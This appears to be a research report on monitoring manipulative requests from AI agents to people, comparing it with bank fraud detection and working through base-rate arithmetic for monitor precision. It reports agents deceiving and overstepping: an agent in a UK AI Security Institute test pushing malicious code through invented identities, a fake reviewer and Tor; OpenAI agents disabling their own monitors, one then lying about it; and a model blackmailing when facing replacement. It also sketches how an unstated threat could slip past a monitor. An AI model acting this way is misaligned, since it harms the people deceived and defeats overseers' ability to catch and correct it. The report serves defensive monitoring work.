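# Monitoring what AI agents ask of humans, with lessons from financial fraud detection

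## Agents' requests and the comparison with fraud

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. There is no agreed exact definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system that can act through tools, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

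An agent sends a person a request when it lacks something it needs or when its designers want a human to make a decision. Most requests are genuine, but some may be manipulative. A monitor is a system that processes requests and their context and flags those that may be manipulative, ideally before the person acts. Banks screen payments for fraud in much the same way, and they have far more experience doing so than anyone has monitoring agents' requests.

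### What agents ask for

The most familiar request is the permission prompt, in which an agent asks its user to allow one action. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for messages from agents to people and gives an ordinary example. An agent has patched the configuration of a web service that was leaking memory, and the service now needs a restart. The agent stops work, sends the responsible engineer a summary of the changes with an approve button, and restarts the service after he clicks it.

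An agent may also ask for information, such as a file or an API key, the string of characters that lets a program log in to an online service. When it has finished a job, it may ask someone to approve the result. At Adobe, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), agents build and check pricing pages, and engineers then receive the finished changes for review. A request for wider access goes further than a permission prompt because the answer covers actions the agent has not yet proposed. For example, a programmer might let the agent run the project's code formatter without asking each time.

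Agents can also hire people through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists jobs there such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting and reviewing a restaurant. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 of the site's job postings, which had a median pay of $25 per worker. One, from an agent's account, was for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Ninety-nine of the postings came through software interfaces rather than the website. A human may have been behind some of those, and workers had no good way to tell because the platform labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human.

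How often each kind of request occurs depends on the product. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 completed turns from Claude Code, its programming agent, by the reason the agent stopped. In 35 per cent of stops, the agent offered the user a choice of approaches. It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague instruction in 13 per cent, to get missing credentials or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval before an action in 11 per cent. Even the questions about approach are part of the request channel, which covers every way an agent asks a person to do, allow, reveal or approve something. The agent chooses which options the person sees and how to describe them.

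Designers deliberately build many of these requests into agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit human confirmation before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files or making purchases. Liang and colleagues suggest that an agent also ask when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold or when it is stuck in a loop.

### What makes a request manipulative

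Researchers usually define manipulation by contrast with honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that manipulation is often covert.

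Researchers still disagree on the details of what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition and traced the differences to four factors: whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether the system plans the influence, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether it does harm. Threats are hard to classify because they are seldom covert. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish coercion from manipulation because coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025), which considers an agent working against the staff of the company that built it, counts threats, bribes and rational persuasion as manipulation.

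Nearly every good request gives reasons, so a monitor should not treat giving reasons as manipulation in itself. A workable definition is that a request is manipulative if the agent tries to get its way by deception, pressure, improper reward or exploiting a person's biases. The same request can therefore be honest or manipulative, depending on how the agent makes it. Suppose an agent asks for the key to a company's servers. If it says that its own login failed, and this is true, the request is honest. If it falsely claims that the security team has already agreed and that the site will go down in ten minutes, the request is manipulative. Whether a payment is improper depends on what it is for. A fee for a delivery is ordinary pay, but money offered to an employee for switching off a safeguard is a bribe.

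Error is harder to separate from manipulation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes agents that pursue their own goals from agents that make honest mistakes, such as believing that a code branch is theirs to delete when it belongs to someone else. An agent with that belief will tell its user something false without manipulating anybody. Carroll and colleagues handle such cases through intent, which they consider present when the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This test is reasonable in principle, but in practice the same false sentence can be a mistake or a lie, and a reviewer may have to find out whether the agent had already read a file that contradicted it.

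Some harmful requests are open about what the job is. Mehta and Deshkumar found postings that offered $12 to $15 a head for opening Google accounts in bulk, and one that offered $60 an hour for impersonating a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings. A marketplace should refuse such jobs, and screening for harmful content is the right tool for catching them. But a posting is not manipulative unless it also lies to the worker or pressures them, and operators who count these postings as manipulation will misjudge how well their monitor catches it.

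Conversely, a manipulative request may have no bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues say the process of manipulation is always harmful because it undermines a person's ability to decide, whether or not a harmful outcome follows. In their experiments with 10,101 participants, the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. So a request's failure to persuade is weak evidence that it was honest.

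### Where the monitor sits and what it reads

The monitor reads each of the agent's requests before it reaches the person. If nothing looks wrong, the monitor passes the request on. Otherwise it raises an alert, which is a request or group of requests that it flags for review. The reviewer can be a person or another model, and need not be the person the agent asked.

Anthropic already runs a similar check on agents' actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges each potentially risky action before the agent carries it out. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscriptions in August 2026, after the company found that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts.

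A request monitor cannot copy that design entirely, because any manipulation would be in the agent's prose. It has to read the agent's arguments, which creates some risk that they will persuade it too. It can also read the user's original instructions, the commands so far and, if the operator allows it, the results from the agent's tools. Without those results, it could not check most factual claims in a request. Anthropic withholds tool results from its checker to keep out hostile text, and accepts that the checker therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

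Dassanayake and colleagues expect explicit threats and promises of reward to be the easiest kinds of manipulation for a monitor to see in a transcript, and appeals to emotion or bias to be harder. Deception may be the hardest, because a monitor that only reads the transcript will miss a false statement unless it knows the truth, and will miss an omission unless it knows the missing fact. These expectations don't come from tests, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Dassanayake and colleagues also stress coverage, since a monitor that reads a company's internal chat doesn't help when the agent emails a stranger or posts a job on a marketplace.

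### Four measures of a monitor

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests, 20 of them manipulative, and a monitor flags 65 of the 1,000 requests, raising one alert for each flagged request. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative requests | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All requests | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are manipulative, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. Recall is the share of manipulative requests that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. Anthropic instead reports the false-negative rate, the share of manipulative requests that the monitor misses, which would be 20 per cent here. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the monitor flags, 49 of 980, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are manipulative,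 16 of 65, or about 25 per cent.

People often confuse the last two. Only one legitimate request in twenty sets off an alert, yet three alerts in four are false, because legitimate requests outnumber manipulative ones by 49 to 1. Recall and the false-positive rate measure how often the monitor flags each kind of request. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the same monitor can have good precision in one company and poor precision in another. Plain accuracy is no help, because this monitor classifies 947 requests correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly.

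### Two kinds of payment fraud

In classic card fraud, a thief obtains a customer's card details and spends the money without the customer's involvement. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, classes this as unauthorised fraud in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. In authorised fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. British firms recorded 3.81 million unauthorised cases in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, and 248,070 authorised cases, with losses of £576.4 million. Authorised fraud made up about 6 per cent of cases but 45 per cent of losses. The average loss was roughly £2,300 per authorised case and £180 per unauthorised one.

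An agent that talks its user into approving the deletion of a database resembles a fraudster who persuades a customer to make a payment. This is a closer parallel for monitoring requests than card theft, which resembles an agent deleting the database without asking. The user and the customer both have the authority to approve the action and do approve it, so checking identity and authority finds nothing wrong.

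UK Finance further divides authorised fraud into two types, a distinction that is also useful for agents' requests. In the first, the criminal diverts a payment the victim meant for a genuine payee. In the second, the victim pays the intended payee for goods or an investment that will never arrive. A bank can often catch a diversion by checking the payee's name. Warnings are less effective in an investment scam, because a victim who trusts the payee tends to pay regardless. Likewise, showing a user the literal command would expose an agent that misdescribes what an approval will do, but not one that describes the command correctly and lies about why it is necessary.

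A monitor of agents' requests has one advantage over a bank because it can read the persuasion itself. UK Finance reports that 66 per cent of authorised fraud begins online and another 17 per cent through telecoms, so the persuasion mostly happens where the bank cannot see it. It now tells banks to look for behavioural signs that someone is manipulating the customer, as well as anything odd in the device or the transaction.

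### How far the comparison holds

Card fraud is rare, and manipulative requests from agents probably are too. UK Finance gives the ratio of card fraud to card turnover in 2025 as 0.057. This figure makes sense only as a percentage, or roughly 6p in every £100, since losses of £594.9 million would then imply about £1 trillion of spending. Nobody can yet give a comparable rate for manipulative requests, so their rarity is inferred from the fact that most agent work is ordinary.

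The comparison with fraud requires less guesswork on volume and scarce attention. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. In banking, the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes several layers of automatic control followed by human investigators, who can check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them if too many are false.

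Fraudsters also change their methods to get around stronger controls. When banks started sending one-time passcodes to confirm card payments, criminals began persuading customers to share the codes. Cavaglieri reports in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* that better controls on bank transfers have led criminals to persuade victims to approve card payments instead. Both methods make theft harder to distinguish from deception. Agents could adapt too, though they would do so through further training or by trying again after a refusal.

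One weakness of the comparison is that payment records consist largely of amounts, times, places and account histories, while an agent's request is mostly language. A payment made from another continent an hour after the last one is clearly odd. But a good agent would also write well-argued requests for access, which is why Dassanayake and colleagues regard rational persuasion as very hard to flag.

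Asking is also often the safe thing for an agent to do. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and its figures for Claude Code show that Claude asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. One of the incidents behind auto mode began when an agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials instead of asking. False alarms cause delays for both payments and requests. But if false alarms on requests also lead developers to train agents to ask less, some of those agents will go ahead without asking. The size of that effect is unknown, but banks have no equivalent worry about honest customers.

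Finally, fraudsters are many different people, whereas thousands of agents may be copies of one model. Copies given similar tasks can be expected to make similar requests, so one good example of a manipulative request might help a monitor catch many others, but a monitor that misses one might miss them all. There is little evidence on this so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to a single model, including an agent's use of fake identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. However, most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

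## What manipulative requests look like

Anyone building a monitor to flag manipulation needs to know what forms it takes and how to recognise each one. Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into incentives, persuasion and deception.

### Incentives, persuasion and deception

An agent can use incentives such as bribes, threats or blackmail to change what a person stands to gain or lose, so that doing what it wants becomes the sensible choice. Dassanayake and colleagues think a few ambitious employees of an AI company might weaken its security if an agent promised them enough.

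Persuasion changes what a person believes or values. It is rational when the agent appeals to reasons that are valid, or at least look valid, and non-rational when the agent exploits emotional, social or cognitive biases. For example, praise can make someone less cautious, and an appeal to group loyalty can make refusal feel like betrayal. An agent can also exploit people's wish to be consistent by getting them to agree to several small requests before it makes a large one. A monitor should let honest rational persuasion through.

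Deception gives the person a false belief that leads them to act as the agent wants. The agent can lie or leave out something that matters. For example, when it asks an engineer to approve a software update, it might say that all the tests passed when two failed. Or it might say truthfully that the main tests passed but not mention that it skipped the security tests.

Real attempts often combine these. Of the 38 techniques that Dassanayake and colleagues list, ten are combinations, such as blackmail with forged material, a reward the agent can't deliver, or a false impression that everyone else already agrees. Combinations can help the monitor because it needs to detect only one of the parts.

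Evidence that a request is manipulative can be in its wording, in the agent's earlier actions, or in facts outside the conversation. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of reward | An agent offers an engineer a share of trading profits for switching off its activity log | The words of the offer |
| Threat | An agent hints that an employee's private emails will come out unless he cancels its replacement | The words, if the threat is open; otherwise the agent's earlier search through his emails |
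| Non-rational persuasion | An agent tells a hesitant user that a real team player would have approved by now | The words, and sometimes a series of earlier requests that grow in size |
| False statement | An agent says that all the tests passed when two failed | The test results in the agent's log; for claims about the wider world, an outside check |
| Omission | An agent asks to delete a database and does not mention that the last backup failed | The backup error in the agent's log, if the monitor can tell that it matters |

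### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published the fullest account of an agent trying to manipulate real people. In July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, took 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran 35 times, took the other two in a single run.

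The most serious actions were attempts to get malicious code into a public software project. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It submitted a pull request, a proposed change that one of the project's maintainers must accept before it takes effect. The agent described the change as a crash fix and said it had reviewed the code itself and thought it was ready. According to AISI's technical report, it also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

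An outsider then warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, and used a second account it had created to pose as another developer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong. It then used its first account to thank the second for its "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between its denial and the second account's comment so that the two would not look coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

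The maintainer refused the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. One member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to.

AISI discovered this through its general security monitoring, not by reading the agent's messages. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, found the pull request, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It has since scanned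 about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

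Outside experts drew different lessons from the incident in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved, since people had asked a system to hack and it hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI models, takes the behaviour very seriously because similar cases have appeared at several developers. Both points seem right. The incident is poor evidence of how often agents lie in ordinary work, but nobody told this agent to lie, and its messages are good examples of what a monitor would have to catch.

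Most monitors would probably have passed the first request if they had read only its text, because honest programmers describe their changes in much the same way. Anyone who examined the code closely would have recognized the request as manipulative, and the agent's log would have exposed the false reviewer, because the same agent had created both accounts and planned the timing. All these requests went to strangers, so a monitor that checked only permission prompts would have missed them all.

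### Threats and offers of reward

The best-known evidence that models will threaten people comes from simulations in 2025. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. These were honeypots, tests that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Researchers then saw similar behaviour in models from other developers.

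*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures by newer models in simulations: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. None of these is blackmail. The 84 per cent figure describes one 2025 model in scenarios that invited blackmail, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often current agents threaten their users.

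A threat or a bribe works only if the target understands it, so the agent usually has to put it into words. This is the main reason to expect a monitor to catch both, but Dassanayake and colleagues describe how an agent could make a threat without stating it. The agent could let an employee know that it has seen something embarrassing, and separately make clear which decision it would prefer, leaving the employee to draw the connection. Neither message contains a threat, so the monitor would have to read them together. Evidence that the agent had searched private files its task did not require would also help.

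Manipulative offers of reward are easy to spot only where rewards are unusual. An agent that asks its user for permission to restart a server has no reason to offer money, so a monitor could reasonably flag any such offer. On a marketplace where agents hire people, every honest posting also offers money, so the monitor has to judge what the payment is for, and the worker may not know either. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares such workers to the crew in a heist film, whose members each learn only their own part of the plan. An agent can manipulate these workers by offering a normal-looking fee and leaving the job's criminal purpose out of the posting.

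Direct evidence on threats and bribes will be hard to get. Researchers can't ethically blackmail volunteers, and Dassanayake and colleagues expect that tests may need AI systems to stand in for the victims. The results may not carry over to people.

### How far models manipulate people

Persuasion is easier to study. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India with the model Gemini 3 Pro. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds, or a choice between two invented food supplements. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting one of the funds, and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal but was instead told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

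The researchers then had another model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8 per cent from the model given only a goal. The lower figure is more worrying for operators, because every agent has a goal and most operators would never tell theirs to manipulate.

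The conversations changed people's minds, most clearly about money. Among participants whose first choice went against the fund the model or the cards promoted, 65 per cent switched sides after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 62 per cent after talking to the model given only a goal, and 35 per cent after reading the cards. Participants could also stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy, and 62, 60 and 52 per cent of the three groups, respectively, did so. The health results were weaker. The model given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening a view people already held.

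These results show that a model can influence people, but not that manipulation caused the influence. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the share of its replies with manipulative cues more than tripled, but the number of people who switched funds barely changed. Much of the effect may have come from ordinary argument, or from having a conversation instead of reading cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were correlated with more, though the researchers treat these correlations as exploratory. Still, the number of manipulative cues in a request would probably be a poor measure of how dangerous it is, so a monitor that ranked requests that way would probably rank them badly.

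The experiments also differ from ordinary work with an agent. The participants were paid volunteers with a dollar or a few pounds at stake, and they spent at least five exchanges on a single question. A programmer may give a permission prompt only a few seconds. Haste might make the programmer easier to manipulate, or it might give the agent too little opportunity to try, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

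Akbulut and colleagues also measured how well the checking model recognised the cues, which is the closest thing to a test of whether they can be detected from text alone. On clear examples labelled by experts, the model's accuracy was 95 per cent, its recall 94 per cent and its precision 93 per cent. The researchers then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the checker had flagged, which left out the obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each reply using written definitions. Against their labels, the model's accuracy fell to 57 per cent and its precision to 70 per cent.

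The labels themselves were unreliable. When experts reviewed a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement with the checking model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the laypeople was slightly below zero. A better model would not fix the whole problem, because people disagree about what it should find in borderline cases. More context might resolve some of the disagreement. For example, "We need to decide today" is false urgency if there is no deadline and useful information if there is one, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

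Slow persuasion is harder still to find in a single message. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an agent that earns trust through months of good safety research, then asks for wider access so that it can do more. Each request would look reasonable, and the manipulation would be visible only across the whole series. They also cite experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained to please users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. A reviewer who checked a few random conversations could easily see nothing wrong.

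### False statements and omissions

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. They show both the value of an agent's log and a gap that no request monitor can fill. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not.

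Zorz (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that both agents were doing routine coding work. The first appears to have treated an ordinary instruction as permission to do something its user had never discussed. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

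Neither agent asked before it acted. An agent that believes it already has permission sends no request, so a request monitor has nothing to examine, and the operator needs a separate check on actions. The programmer would rely on the false denial, however, when deciding whether to accept the work, and anyone with a record of the agent's commands could have disproved it. A monitor should therefore read what agents tell people about their own work as well as their requests.

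There is wider evidence that logs expose this kind of lie. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. Yet no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

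That conclusion is probably too reassuring. A list of known incidents omits any that nobody discovered, including those where the agent left no trace. The OpenAI cases also show agents switching off monitoring during ordinary work, whether or not they meant to hide anything. A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot edit it or stop the recording.

Logs are most useful for checking claims about the agent's own actions. If an agent says it ran the security tests, the monitor can look for the test run in the log. To check a claim about the wider world, such as a claim that a customer agreed to a refund, the monitor has to consult another record or call the customer. Omissions are harder to catch, even with a complete log, because the monitor has to find the one line among perhaps thousands that the person would have wanted to know about.

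Checking statements against a log will also flag honest mistakes. Strictly speaking, these alerts are false positives and lower the monitor's precision, but the person about to approve the work would still want to know about the mistakes.

### Whether deception is really the hardest to catch

Dassanayake and colleagues rank open offers and threats as the easiest to catch and deception as the hardest. Their ranking is convincing for a monitor that sees only the agent's messages. The AISI agent's false reviewer sounded like any other developer, and such a monitor can't tell whether a sentence like "all tests passed" is true.

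The ranking depends heavily on what the monitor may read, though. If it can read the agent's log, false statements about the agent's own work should be some of the easiest manipulation to catch, because the monitor can check them against the record. Appeals to guilt or loyalty are harder to check. The log may show that a deadline is invented, but it can't show whether a plea for help is fair, and the experts' disagreement over borderline replies suggests that this will stay difficult to judge. With good access to logs, the hardest kinds of manipulation to catch are likely to be subtle persuasion and omission.

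Nobody has tested either ranking on agents' actual requests. Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues come closest, but they don't cover bribes, blackmail or omissions, and their checking model worked from conversations about public policy. The case for giving a monitor the log rests on a modest number of incidents and on the fact that a false claim is easier to catch when the monitor can check it against the record. That is enough reason for builders to ask for log access first, before a more capable model to read the messages.

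## Estimating how many alerts will be false

Even a monitor that can read the agent's log will flag some honest requests. An operator can use the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate to estimate what share of the alerts will be false. The base rate is the hardest of the three to find.

### The formula for precision

Call the base rate π, the recall r and the false-positive rate f, and suppose that agents send N requests. Then πN of the requests are manipulative, and the monitor flags a share r of them, which makes πrN true alerts. The other (1 − π)N requests are legitimate, and the monitor flags a share f of them, which makes (1 − π)fN false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

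precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause (here, manipulation) once we have seen the evidence (here, an alert). Most people's intuitions about such problems are poor. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

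Axelsson wrote about software that searches computer logs for break-ins, but the same arithmetic applies to fraud. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, consider a detector that correctly classifies 99 per cent of legitimate records and 99 per cent of fraudulent ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records it flags will be fraudulent.

### An example with 100,000 requests a day

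Suppose a large company's agents send 100,000 requests a day, of which two, on average, are manipulative. The monitor has a recall of 89 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. On an average day, it catches 1.8 of the two manipulative requests and flags 400 of the 99,998 legitimate ones. Its precision is 0.44 per cent, so reviewers would read about 226 alerts for each real case.

These three rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them for manipulative requests. The recall and false-positive rate come from tests of a detector built for another purpose. The base rate matches the one Axelsson assumed for an imaginary network with a couple of dozen users, where two of the 100,000 events logged each day were break-ins.

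Better recall would hardly help. A monitor that caught both manipulative requests every day would still have a precision of only 0.5 per cent. The false-positive rate matters far more, and the formula can be turned round to find the rate needed for a target precision p:

f = πr(1 − p) / ((1 − π)p)

For 10 per cent of alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.016 per cent, or 16 false alerts a day. That is 25 times lower than in the example, and an operator would need a very large sample of legitimate requests to confirm a rate that low. For half the alerts to be true, the rate would have to be below 0.002 per cent.

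The table adds a second base rate, one in 1,000. Recall is 89 per cent throughout.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4% | 1.8 | 400 | 0.44% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.016% | 1.8 | 16 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 89 | 400 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.016% | 89 | 16 | 85% |

With a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, manipulation can become 50 times more common while alerts rise only from about 402 to 489 a day, so a manager who watches only the length of the alert queue might not notice.

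Axelsson concludes that a false-alarm rate should be judged against the expected number of intrusions rather than the number of harmless events. Even a rate of 0.4 per cent is 200 times the base rate of one in 50,000. Axelsson compared published results for intrusion detectors with what the imaginary network would need, and several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

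An alert can be useful even when its precision is low. In the first row of the table, a flagged request is more than 200 times as likely to be manipulative as a request picked at random. If a second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about half of the requests flagged by both would be manipulative. Real checks are unlikely to be that independent, because different models often misclassify the same sentences.

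The absence of an alert is less informative than it looks, because 99.998 per cent of requests would be honest even without a monitor. About one in 450,000 of the requests that the monitor passes is manipulative, so an operator could truthfully say that more than 99.999 per cent of them are honest, but most of those would have been honest anyway.

### Base rates in payments

The best European figures come from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which collect fraud data from payment companies across the European Economic Area. According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion card payments made in 2024 were fraudulent, or about one in 6,500. For credit transfers, in which a customer sends money straight from a bank account, the rate was 0.002 per cent, or roughly one in 50,000.

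The last column below shows what the example monitor's precision would be at each base rate, given its recall of 89 per cent and false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent.

| Payments in 2024 | Share that were fraudulent, by number | Precision of the example monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Remote card payments, such as online purchases | 0.068% | 13% |
| All card payments | 0.015% | 3% |
| Cash withdrawals | 0.005% | 1% |
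| Card payments in person | 0.003% | 0.7% |
| Credit transfers | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| Direct debits | 0.0004% | 0.09% |

Credit transfers are the closest match for manipulative requests. In 71 per cent of fraudulent transfers, up from 55 per cent a year earlier, the fraudster had manipulated the payer into sending the money. Very roughly one in 70,000 of all credit transfers is a fraud of this kind. In card fraud, the fraudster usually places the order, and manipulating the payer accounts for only 2 or 3 per cent of the total.

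Fraud is 22 times as common in remote card payments as in payments made in person, so the average rate for all card payments describes neither. The rate of deception in agents' requests probably varies at least as much. An agent has little to gain by lying when it asks for permission to run a code formatter, but it may have a good deal to gain when it emails a stranger asking them to accept some code. An operator should therefore estimate a separate base rate for each route by which agents reach people, and expect the same monitor to be much more precise on some routes than on others.

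All these figures are probably lower than the true base rates. They leave out attempts that banks blocked, whereas a base rate should describe requests before any screening. They also leave out fraud that nobody noticed, which is recorded as legitimate business, as Bolton and Hand point out. The figures make a base rate of one in 50,000 plausible for a rare kind of deception, but they describe human criminals, so they are not evidence about how often agents deceive.

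### How often AI systems manipulate people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest relevant study, though it is about chatbots. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from about a week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. In 0.048 per cent, there were signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted. In another category, 0.018 per cent showed signs that people had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who are misled may never realise it or may not return to say so.

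With a base rate of one in 1,300, the example monitor would have a precision of about 14 per cent. But the study did not measure manipulative requests. The most common problem it found was sycophancy, in which Claude agreed too readily with something the user already believed, and users often sought that agreement. In a manipulative request, by contrast, the agent tries to get something from the person. The study also rated whole conversations, most of which probably contained no request that a monitor would screen. It mainly rated how a conversation could affect someone, regardless of what the model was trying to achieve.

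The study's breakdown by subject may be more useful. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. This suggests lower rates among programming agents than among chatbots people confide in, although programming agents have other reasons to deceive, such as getting unfinished work approved.

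User complaints would not fill the gap. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is closer to the right setting. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agents' reasoning and tool use after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that tens of millions of interactions were reviewed, which is enough to find very rare events. But the system looks for anything that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, including cases where an agent gets round a security restriction without asking anybody for anything. So even a perfect count of its findings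 would not give the base rate of manipulative requests.

Experiments produce much higher rates. When Akbulut and colleagues gave their model only a goal, 8.8 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative cue. At that base rate, more than 95 per cent of the example monitor's alerts would be true. There would also be about 7,800 true alerts a day, and many of them might involve only a slightly pushy sentence. The base rate depends heavily on how serious a case must be before the operator counts it, so the operator should settle that before estimating anything.

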